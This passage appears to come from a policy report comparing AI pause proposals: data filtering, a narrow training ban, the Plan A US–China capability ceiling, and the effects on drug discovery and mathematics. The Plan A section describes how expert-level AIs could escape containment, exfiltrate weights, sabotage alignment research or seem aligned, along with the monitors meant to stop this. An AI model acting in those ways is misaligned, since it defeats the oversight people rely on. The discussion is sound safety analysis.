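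Further training can also restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered protein models on the viral proteins they had left out, and even the largest model caught up for less than $80 of computing. This took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/400 of what MIRI's treaty would allow without approval. Training on lab measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, also closed 63% of the original gap on one set of viral tests and 33% on another.

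Filtering held up better in O'Brien and colleagues' language models, which resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens, while other safeguards failed after less than a tenth of that. Maiwald and colleagues still estimate that undoing the filter would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. The protein data are mostly public, but O'Brien and colleagues think getting suitable text could be a bigger obstacle than the retraining, since the research dataset they used, with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make.

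Turning a protein model into an AI researcher would probably cost far more than $80. Viral proteins consist of the same amino acids as other proteins, so the filtered models already had most of what they needed to learn about them. A model that had seen only proteins would have to learn language, mathematics and programming from the beginning, which would probably take about as much computation as training a new model. Filtering is therefore better at keeping a specialist model from learning distant subjects than at keeping a biology model from learning dangerous biology.

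Filtering may also do little about a model's goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If seeking power is such a tendency, a model could develop it without having read about it. MIRI expects this to happen in a large enough medical model, and Bengio is trying to prevent it by changing how models learn.

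### Why the narrower ban is harder to enforce

Millidge concedes that his ban would be harder to enforce than a plain limit on computation. Inspectors can enforce a plain limit by counting chips and the hours they run, without knowing what a model is learning. Under his ban, the legality of a large training run would depend on its datasets and practice tasks, so inspectors would have to monitor all of them continuously.

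Inspectors could afford to scan the text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $11,500 at the hourly rate of $4 per GPU that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Checking practice tasks would be harder. For example, a company might have an agent train software to recognise cancer cells under a microscope, which would give the agent practice in machine learning even though the subject is pathology.

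Millidge expects companies to exploit such cases. They would argue that practice in AI research makes a model better at biology, and so build a model capable of self-improvement "by accident". If skills transfer between fields as weakly as he believes, inspectors could reply that a biology model doesn't need the practice. But a company could point to the protein experiment, where related data provided about a third of the improvement, and ask inspectors to allow the practice because it might help.

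Millidge's ban would also leave the large clusters of training chips in place. A company or government that abandoned the pause could switch them from biology to a general model right away, whereas a plain cap on computing would prevent anyone from building such clusters. He thinks companies would have less reason to break his rules, since they could stay in business.

Governments could reduce the problem by combining the two approaches. Millidge thinks specialisation would bring large gains even under a strict limit on total computation. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, developers could train biology models on filtered text, and even if the filter failed, the models would still be well below the frontier. Governments could make exceptions to the limit only for models trained purely on DNA or protein sequences, because such data are easy to check.

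## Raising a shared capability ceiling in steps

Most of the plans described so far would hold general AI near its present level or below it. Plan A would let general models keep improving, but only up to a limit that the United States and China raise together. The AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026 as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it by ten years.

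Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, defended the plan in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story but isn't listed as an author, described the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI is the main issue of the 2028 American election, and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. Both countries stop developing AI for about six months while they set up inspections. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready, so engineers would have to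 start on it before the deal.

Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in Astral Codex Ten, rejects several critics' comparison of chip tracking to a "global panopticon". Kokotajlo points out that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so nobody would have to search people's laptops.

The data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity, so outside scientists and rival companies could see how each model was made. Conversations with customers would stay private. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would still train and sell models, and those that were behind could catch up by copying the leaders' methods. Nobody would have to publish a model's parameters, because terrorists could use published parameters to make a version without safeguards.

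In the early 2030s, both countries raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. By the middle of the decade, AI is as good as the top human experts in almost every profession. The ceiling then stays there while AIs of that level work on alignment. If they can't solve it, the halt can last indefinitely, but in the story they succeed by about 2040. People then give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and the AIs go on to build superintelligence.

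### How an economy could double every year

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and the story's growth figures are enormous. An AI as good as a top expert could work faster and more cheaply than the expert, and factories could build chips and robots much faster than human populations grow. Kokotajlo thinks this workforce of AIs and robots might double once or twice a year.

Suppose an economy has 100 human workers and one AI worker, who all produce the same amount, and the number of AI workers doubles twice a year. There are 4 AI workers after one year, 16 after two, 64 after three and 256 after four. Total output grows by 3% in the first year, 12% in the second, 41% in the third and 117% in the fourth. Growth starts at an almost ordinary rate and rises sharply as the number of AI workers approaches the number of humans.

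In the story, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments then hold it to about one doubling a year by limiting the number of new chips and robots and making companies pay for permits. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* gives 50% growth for 2032. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

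These figures are scenarios from the group's own economic model, not measurements. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, and no data exist on an economy in which AI can do nearly every job. The example above assumes that each new worker adds as much as the last, which requires ever more energy, land and materials. A robot crew still needs a building site and planning permission, and concrete takes weeks to reach full strength. Windfall Trust reports that critics also dispute how much automated research would speed up progress and how quickly firms would adopt the results.

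The growth also begins before AI reaches the level of top experts, so in the model, somewhat weaker systems must already be able to replace a lot of human labour. Kokotajlo expects much less from a freeze at today's level and compares its effects to those of the internet.

### Cures, a dividend and very few jobs

Alexander hopes for cancer cures by 2035 and an end to poverty and disease within a decade. Kokotajlo expects robots to build good housing for everyone who wants it. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work. The rest can live on a citizens' dividend, which the government funds with revenue from chip and robot permits.

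Astral Codex Ten puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, which interviewed two of the people who wrote the plan, gives a figure of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040.

These sums are hard to reconcile with the growth figures. At $1.6 million each, 340 million Americans would receive about $540 trillion a year, roughly 18 times today's US economy. An economy that doubled four times would be only 16 times as large, so the dividend would exceed its entire output. The story ties the dividend to the production of computing power, which may grow much faster than the rest of the economy, so the dollar amounts are probably a poor guide to what people could buy. Still, a tenth of $1.6 million would be more than most Americans earn now.

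People would lose much of their power over governments along with their wages. Kokotajlo himself worries that governments would have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Workers today can strike, and a government that ruins their livelihoods loses tax revenue. People who lived on the dividend would have little power except their votes, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out.

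Besides the dividend, Kokotajlo proposes AI advisers to help voters judge policies. He thinks open training records would make it harder for a president or chief executive to build AIs secretly loyal to them, but he accepts that openness alone wouldn't stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary", even if people are happy with the wealth. In the story, foreigners get a smaller dividend than Americans, which he considers realistic but would like to change.

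### Why a pause can be too long

The group also considered a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which people keep using existing models but nobody develops new ones. Kokotajlo's main objection is that a deal probably couldn't hold for decades, but he told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that one could.

Alexander uses arms control as a precedent for how long an AI deal might last. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If researchers had made little progress on alignment by the time an AI deal collapsed, the race would resume with the same dangers as before. This happened about twice in the group's war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Governments limited computing power so tightly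 that alignment research hardly advanced, and then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AIs took over.

A longer pause would also give more time to anyone with hidden chips. If inspectors missed 1.5% of China's chips, China could use them for a secret project. The group estimates that this project would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. It could eventually overtake the frontier if all other development had halted, but under Plan A the open projects would keep advancing, and governments could adjust the pace of those projects to stay ahead.

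Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears a small secret project could succeed much sooner should fear the present race even more. If 1% of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, he reasons, companies with the other 99% could probably produce it in a few months.

Better chips and algorithms also limit how long the slowdown can last, as they do for the hardwired pause, because a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks these dangers rule out a delay of centuries but not one of decades. The group also modelled the best length for a slowdown, and Kokotajlo remembers the answer being close to ten years.

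The same reasons count against Plan A, though less heavily. It needs a deal that lasts about five times as long as the one with Iran, and both countries would have to open their most valuable laboratories to a rival, which is more than the nuclear treaties required.

### A faster race if the deal fails

Plan A also creates a danger that Plan S could avoid. Countries would keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed they could race much faster than before. In Kokotajlo's example, companies are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 but only a month away in 2033, because they have more computing power. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem.

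The plan would let the United States and China destroy each other's new data centres. Engineers could design the chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its home territory.

Davidson objects that the United States might let China cheat, because destroying China's data centres would mean losing its own in return. This becomes more likely as the plan succeeds. By 2036, the new chips would produce much of America's income and support the dividend, so a president who gave the order would take away most Americans' livelihoods. Kokotajlo agrees that the loss would be huge, and wants it to be, so that neither country would make the threat over a tariff. But he concedes that if a rival's project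 looked probably safe, other countries might be too afraid of the loss to stop it.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and let the software improve. If the deal then failed, countries would need time to build more computing power before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable, but he prefers his own version because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks spare computing power could be used to make AI safer. For example, models whose reasoning people can read might need ten times as much computing power.

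### Who decides when the ceiling rises

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedure for making decisions. The plan covers how governments would see each other's chips and threaten to destroy them, but has little on how they would settle a disagreement about what to allow.

Kokotajlo's own account largely confirms this. Each country would regulate its own companies. Suppose a Chinese company developed models that keep learning on the job, which could make existing alignment methods fail. China's regulator might approve them while the American government wanted them stopped. The two governments would then argue and perhaps impose tariffs or other penalties, and the United States would destroy the data centres only if it were extremely frightened. Alexander's picture of two countries raising the ceiling at the same rate assumes that they have already agreed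 on the rate.

The looseness is deliberate, because Kokotajlo doesn't want a single global regulator and hopes that formal procedures will develop over time. But he thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a model that looks safe but isn't, especially in the early years, when they have the least experience. Public training records would help, since a company's rivals would have a commercial reason to point out dangers to the regulator, though they would also have a reason to exaggerate them.

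### Containing a billion experts

The AIs used during the halt would be far stronger than any used now. A system that can work alone and match top experts in almost every profession is limited only compared with superintelligence, and it would fall into the strictest category of Aguirre's test.

The ceiling also limits each AI's ability, but not the number of AIs or how fast they think. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, which would produce 100 billion years of expert thought every year. Together they might get around a safeguard that no single human expert could defeat.

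He thinks people could still control the AIs, because human experts could judge whether work at this level had been done properly. His case for safety relies on containment, so the AIs wouldn't have to be fully aligned at first. Guards would search everyone who entered or left the data centres. AIs from rival companies would watch each AI and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Other teams would try to defeat the monitoring so that engineers could fix its weaknesses.

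Alexander adds that the network connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its parameters out. If copying a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, had to take at least 20 years, the connection could carry about 16 kilobytes a second, or roughly 4,000 tokens of text. AIs that did much of the world's work would have to send out far more than that, so inspectors would have to let ordinary work through and make sure it didn't contain hidden pieces of the model.

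OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July, and top-expert AIs would be much better at escaping. But OpenAI's defences were much weaker than the ones Plan A calls for, so the incident doesn't prove that containment would fail. Even a contained AI could do serious harm by sabotaging the alignment research that the plan depends on. According to Kokotajlo, people at MIRI expect things to go wrong even earlier, when officials approve AIs that only appear to be aligned.

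### The interests of the AIs

Kokotajlo and Alexander justify containing the AIs by the danger they pose to people. If the AIs had experiences or interests, holding them would also need a moral justification. Companies would keep billions of them in guarded buildings, read their thoughts, retrain their values and put them to work without pay. Researchers would deliberately create some misaligned AIs to study them.

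Alexander suggests being ready to trade with AIs that escape or nearly escape, instead of treating them purely as enemies. Trading would give those AIs something, but the proposal is a safety measure and offers nothing to an AI that stays where it is and follows instructions.

Nobody knows whether such AIs would have interests, and their ability to do an expert's job as well as a person does not settle the question. Plan S would avoid creating them. Plan A's halt could give researchers time to investigate, but the AIs would already be at work during that time.

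### The authors' own odds

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. Their guesses at the probability that it, or something like it, happens range from 5% to 20%. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan is adopted, and that he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these guesses imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

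Kokotajlo accepts this risk because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the current race continues. Someone who put the danger of the race at 10% would find Plan A less attractive, but would probably also put the danger of Plan A below 15%.

About ten of the group's roughly 100 war games started from Plan A, and these went better on average. In one game, however, the AIs were aligned, and the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The games are weak evidence for the plan because the Plan A games began with both governments already wanting a deal.

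Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. He thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks research and training may now take about half. He guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25% to 50% and make existing models slightly cheaper to use.

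## What medical research and science could gain

All the plans described so far would leave scientists some AI, and supporters of these plans often name medicine first among the benefits. How much patients would gain depends on which parts of drug development AI can speed up. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, quotes an estimate that a new drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Testing the drug in people takes most of that time, but AI has so far helped mainly with the earlier stages.

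### From target to patient

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug is meant to change. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) sees the difficulty of finding the right target as a main reason drug development is slow and often fails. She wants AI that can predict how human cells respond to any disturbance that causes disease.

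Existing models can help with narrow research questions. AlphaGenome, a specialist model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would alter the activity of nearby genes. This is useful because many mutations linked to disease lie outside genes. A geneticist with 200 suspicious mutations could use the model to choose the ten to test first. But the model predicts what happens in cells, and a change in a gene's activity doesn't necessarily make anyone ill.

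Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target. AI can propose and rank molecules, so chemists have fewer to make and test. General models can do some of this too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins to bind to 15 targets with little human help. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 90% for one target to zero for another. Researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively. A protein that binds to its target in the laboratory is also still a long way from being a medicine.

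The next step is testing in cells and animals. AI can help plan these tests and analyse the results, but mice still need time to breed and grow tumours. Robots don't yet save much work either. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, said that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. The work involves many small decisions based on faint signals.

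Drug trials in people have three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to a few people, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a dose. In phase 2, they test whether it seems to work in patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often hundreds or thousands of people.

AI can shorten the paperwork around clinical trials. Energy Daily, citing the Financial Times, reported that Novo Nordisk had cut the time it needs to prepare clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. If a company saved ten weeks after each of the three trial phases, the drug would reach patients about seven months sooner. Energy Daily also wrote that Anthropic had designed its model to cut clinical trials from three years to one month, but this can only apply to the work around a trial, because a year of treatment still takes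 a year.

Regulators then review the results, and the manufacturer has to show that it can make every batch to the same standard. Dattani and Trefethen's podcast *Hard Drugs* also covers manufacture and delivery, and discusses economic limits as well as those of biology and data. For example, there may be no company willing to make a cheap, effective drug for a disease of poor countries.

### Saving time or raising the success rate

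A molecule usually takes four to five years to reach its first test in people, according to *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Suppose a drug takes 15 years to reach patients, including four and a half years before that first test. If AI halved this early period, patients would get the drug two and a quarter years sooner. Even if AI did all the early work overnight, they would still wait ten and a half years.

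AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. Suppose half of all drugs pass phase 1, 30% of those pass phase 2, 60% of the remainder pass phase 3, and regulators approve 90% of what is left. These are round numbers, close to the industry's record in the 2010s. The share that gets all the way through is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 8%

A research programme that puts 12 new drugs into trials every year would therefore eventually produce about one approved drug a year. The table shows how many it would have produced 20 and 30 years after it began.

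| What AI changes | Approved drugs after 20 years | Approved drugs after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 15 |
| Halves the time before human tests | About 7 | About 17 |
| Doubles the success rate | 10 | 30 |
| Both | About 14 | About 34 |

Over 30 years, the faster start adds about 15% to the number of approved drugs, and doubling the success rate adds 100%. Doubling the success rate would also halve the number of trials needed for each approved drug, and trials are expensive. The faster start could add more than 15% if chemists used the time saved to design twice as many drugs, but that would require funding and patients for twice as many trials.

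It isn't clear that AI raises the success rate of drugs in clinical trials. Bilodeau reports that few AI drugs have reached trials, and that these tend to do better than traditional drugs in phase 1 but may not keep this advantage later. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so good chemistry helps a lot. In phase 2, a safe drug can still fail because its target has little to do with the disease. If AI raised the phase 1 rate from 50% to 85% and the later rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 8% to about 14%. If all the extra drugs failed in phase 2, the overall rate would stay at 8%, and companies would have paid for more phase 2 trials.

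AI-chosen drugs can also fail early. Verge Genomics used AI to find a candidate drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but it didn't get beyond an early trial.

### The drug that has got furthest

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is probably the best test so far of how much AI can help develop a new drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar. According to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one AI system helped select the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated the molecule. DonanımHaber reports that early discovery took 18 months and involved 78 molecules, and that the drug was ready for human tests in under two years.

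In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took one of several doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

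A difference of almost 119 millilitres is encouraging because existing drugs usually only slow the decline. But the 71 patients were split among several groups, so a few unusual patients could change a group's average a good deal. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that gets worse over years.

A phase 3 trial that began in September 2026 should settle much of this. It is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The drug could therefore reach Chinese patients in 2029 or 2030. This last stage alone would take longer than the two or three years AI saved at the beginning.

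Even if rentosertib's trial succeeds, one drug isn't enough to show whether AI has raised the success rate, since about one in twelve drugs succeeds without it. But the drug does show how much is possible without better general models. Insilico discovered it with specialist tools and had published the whole discovery process by 2024.

### Where specialist models have worked

AlphaFold changed biology before it changed medicine. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. According to Transformer, scientists had needed about 50 years to work out half of them by experiment, and a doctoral student could take years to get usable pictures of a handful. A researcher can now look up a likely shape in seconds and start designing molecules to fit it.

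Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, points out in The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* that AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development. A protein's shape helps a chemist design a drug that blocks it, but the chemist can't tell from the shape whether blocking the protein will help the patient, or what else the drug will do in the liver. Transformer reports that no drug labelled as discovered by AI has reached the market.

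AlphaFold also had unusually good conditions that much of medicine lacks. Scientists had spent decades filling a public database with protein structures in a standard format, the model always had to produce the same kind of answer, and laboratories could check that answer.

In 2020, researchers at MIT used a small neural network to search for new antibiotics. They trained it on about 2,300 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and then used it to rank about 6,000 existing compounds. When they tested 99 of the top-ranked ones in the laboratory, 51 worked. One of these, halicin, which other scientists had first studied as a diabetes drug, killed several kinds of resistant bacteria and cleared infections in mice.

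This worked well because bacteria grow overnight, so a laboratory can collect thousands of clear results cheaply. A new antibiotic still has to go through human trials. It may then earn its maker very little because doctors sensibly keep new antibiotics in reserve, and better AI would not change that.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, a general model, had discovered a new enzyme system with repeats similar to those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

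Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that about 950 agents found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme in 21 hours and picked out 20 for a closer look, which would have taken an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA next to an odd-looking enzyme gene. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the gene and repeats do as a system, and Anthropic released the results before other scientists had reviewed them.

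A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems with Claude through a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) is one of several reports on the dispute.

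Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he couldn't prove it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says his material may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists and that its lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Researchers also often make the same discovery independently, and Amodei said a Stanford team had described a comparable but distinct system.

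If Mestre's second explanation is right, the case is good evidence that AI can help experts search, but weak evidence that it can make discoveries alone. Finkelstein thinks AI agents are useful because they can quickly follow a very large number of unproductive paths, where a student would get tired or bored. A laboratory could keep using 2026 models this way throughout a pause, and could search larger databases by running more agents.

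Such a find would take a long time to help a patient. In 1987, scientists first noticed the repeats later named CRISPR, and regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in 2023. AI might shorten that 36-year gap, but Anthropic's agents have only done the equivalent of the 1987 observation.

### Would more intelligence remove the delays?

Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is the best-known case for much faster progress. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners. In Pierson's summary in The Atlantic, these could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and might cut cancer deaths by 95%. By comparison, the American cancer death rate has fallen by 34% since its peak in 1991, according to American Cancer Society figures quoted by Shimabukuro (2026).

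Pierson, whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer. She expects AI to contribute to a cure but not to produce one soon. She argues that AI does best where it can generate unlimited data, experiment freely and see exactly what happens, as in chess. Cancer data, by contrast, come from slow experiments and from patients, and doctors can't ethically experiment on patients just to see what happens.

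There is also less usable data than people assume. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and researchers have no database for it comparable to the protein database used to train AlphaFold. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills it, so a scientist can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Many old results are in notebooks, with important details missing.

Optimists reply that a much more intelligent AI would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and find patterns that people missed in old data. Some of this is surely right. Pierson's students used to write code to analyse medical data and now describe what they want in plain English. But existing models produced that gain, and she thinks scientists still underuse them.

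Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only a little better than the old ones, so doctors need many patients to detect the difference. The statistics support this, since the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If a trial needs 1,600 patients to detect a certain improvement, it needs about 400 to detect one twice as large and about 100 to detect one four times as large. Doctors could enrol 100 patients much sooner than 1,600.

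Researchers would still have to wait for trial results. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out that a trial measuring whether patients stay in remission for five years takes five years, however good the drug is. She and Amodei both want trials to use earlier signs, such as a substance in the blood that predicts survival. AI could help find such signs, but researchers would have to confirm them in trials run at normal speed before relying on them.

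Whether Amodei is right therefore depends partly on the disease. His view is plausible for sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis, which each have a single molecular cause, so a drug that corrects it can have a large effect that shows up quickly. It is much less plausible for Alzheimer's disease or most cancers, where researchers often don't know what to correct and the outcome takes years to appear. His timetable of five to ten years for most major diseases looks too short even if AI becomes as capable as he expects, because a typical drug designed tomorrow would spend about ten years in trials and review.

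### What the Erdős problems suggest

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that stronger general models can do things existing ones can't. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, chose 68 that he considered both difficult and significant. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

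Epoch AI also ran Astra repeatedly on the two problems it had solved. Across all its attempts, Astra solved one problem six times out of six and the other four times out of four, and no solution cost more than $271. It could therefore reliably do something that the other four models had failed to do. If governments had frozen AI in August, mathematicians might have waited years for those results. A claim that existing models were good enough for science would have been wrong within a month, at least for mathematics.

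By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. If a pause began in December, mathematicians could keep using Astra but would lose whatever the next generation of AI could solve.

But older models may be better than their score of zero suggests. They had to write each proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, which can take far more work than finding the proof. An AI proof about another Erdős problem was 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. According to a comment thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable both proved one of Astra's ten earlier results in an ordinary chat after OpenAI announced them. Perhaps nobody had asked them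 the right question before, but knowing that a model has already solved a problem is a useful hint about where to look.

More computing also helped without any new training. Bigger budgets and several attempts at most problems raised Astra's total from two solutions to five, but this cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

Medicine is unlikely to follow the same pattern because testing an idea takes longer and involves patients. Lean can check whether each proof is valid, although according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement captures the right question and that the answer matters. Astra needed about 16 hours for each of its two solutions in the original run, and its failures cost only money. The rentosertib trial will treat each patient for a year to test one idea. If the drug fails, the only benefit of 320 people's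 participation will be the knowledge that it doesn't work.

In some parts of drug development, especially molecule design and data analysis, researchers can check an idea quickly, as they can in mathematics. Stronger models would probably help most in these stages, but they are already among the fastest. The worked example suggests that to make a large difference to patients, the models would have to improve the choice of targets and so raise the success rate. We can't tell from the Erdős results whether they could do that.

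### What a pause would forgo

How much science loses depends on what the pause forbids. The table is a rough judgement based on the evidence above.

| Work | Available from existing models | Needs new specialist models | Probably needs stronger general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Searching papers and DNA databases | Better predictions of how mutations and drugs affect cells | New explanations of diseases with many causes |
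| Designing molecules | Many protein binders and drug candidates | Better predictions of binding and side effects | Solving targets on which current designs all fail |
| Laboratory work | Planning experiments and analysing results | Reading images of particular tissues | Running delicate experiments with robots |
| Trials and approval | Documents and patient searches | Earlier signs that a treatment is working | Drugs with much larger effects, if Amodei is right |
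| Mathematics | Some hard open problems | Better proof-writing tools | Many of the problems Astra can't solve |

The first column is valuable, and laboratories have only begun to use it. The second would remain possible under a pause with exemptions for specialist models, such as Millidge's, but not under a ban on all training. These models could do the most for drug development in the near term, because several have already worked and they would keep improving as scientists collected new data. The entries in the last column are the least certain, and some may need better robots or more data rather than a better model.

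A short pause would change little for patients at first. If trials and approval take about ten years, companies have already designed, or will very soon design, most of the new drugs that will reach patients before 2036. A two-year pause from 2027 would mainly delay drugs due in the late 2030s, and only those that researchers couldn't find with existing models or new specialist ones. Urgent vaccines and drugs with very large effects could be exceptions, since regulators can approve these much faster.

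Scientists could use a pause to collect data that a later model will need. The investor Jory Bell told Transformer that he now favours companies that have found ways to build datasets in areas of biology that lack them. A hospital that began following 10,000 cancer patients in 2027, with regular blood samples and biopsies, would have ten years of records by 2037. An AI in 2030 could learn from only the first three years of those records, however intelligent it was.

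## What health care, education and incomes could gain

A clinic or a school can start using an existing AI model within weeks, whereas a new drug takes years to reach patients. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote Plan A, told 80,000 Hours that even if AI progress stopped today, existing models would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet has. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, has since said that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy because people have "barely scratched the surface".

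Kokotajlo offers this as a guess, but he gives reasons. Companies could keep building data centres to run the existing models, so AI would do more work even if the quality of that work stayed the same. He also thinks people have found only a fraction of what the models can do and have hardly begun to build software and businesses around them. Uses of the web also took time to develop, with online banks and shops spreading over the two decades after it opened to the public in 1991.

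However, the internet itself improved a lot in that time. Connections became far faster, and people began to use the web on their phones. A frozen model would get cheaper to run and easier to use, but it would still fail at the tasks it can't do now.

The internet's effect on incomes was also smaller than its effect on daily life. American output per hour grew roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year faster from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s than in the two decades before, and economists credit computers and the internet with much of the difference. Ten years of that extra growth makes an economy 10% to 16% larger than it would otherwise be. Most families would welcome that gain, but it is far smaller than the 85% a year in Plan A's story.

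### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

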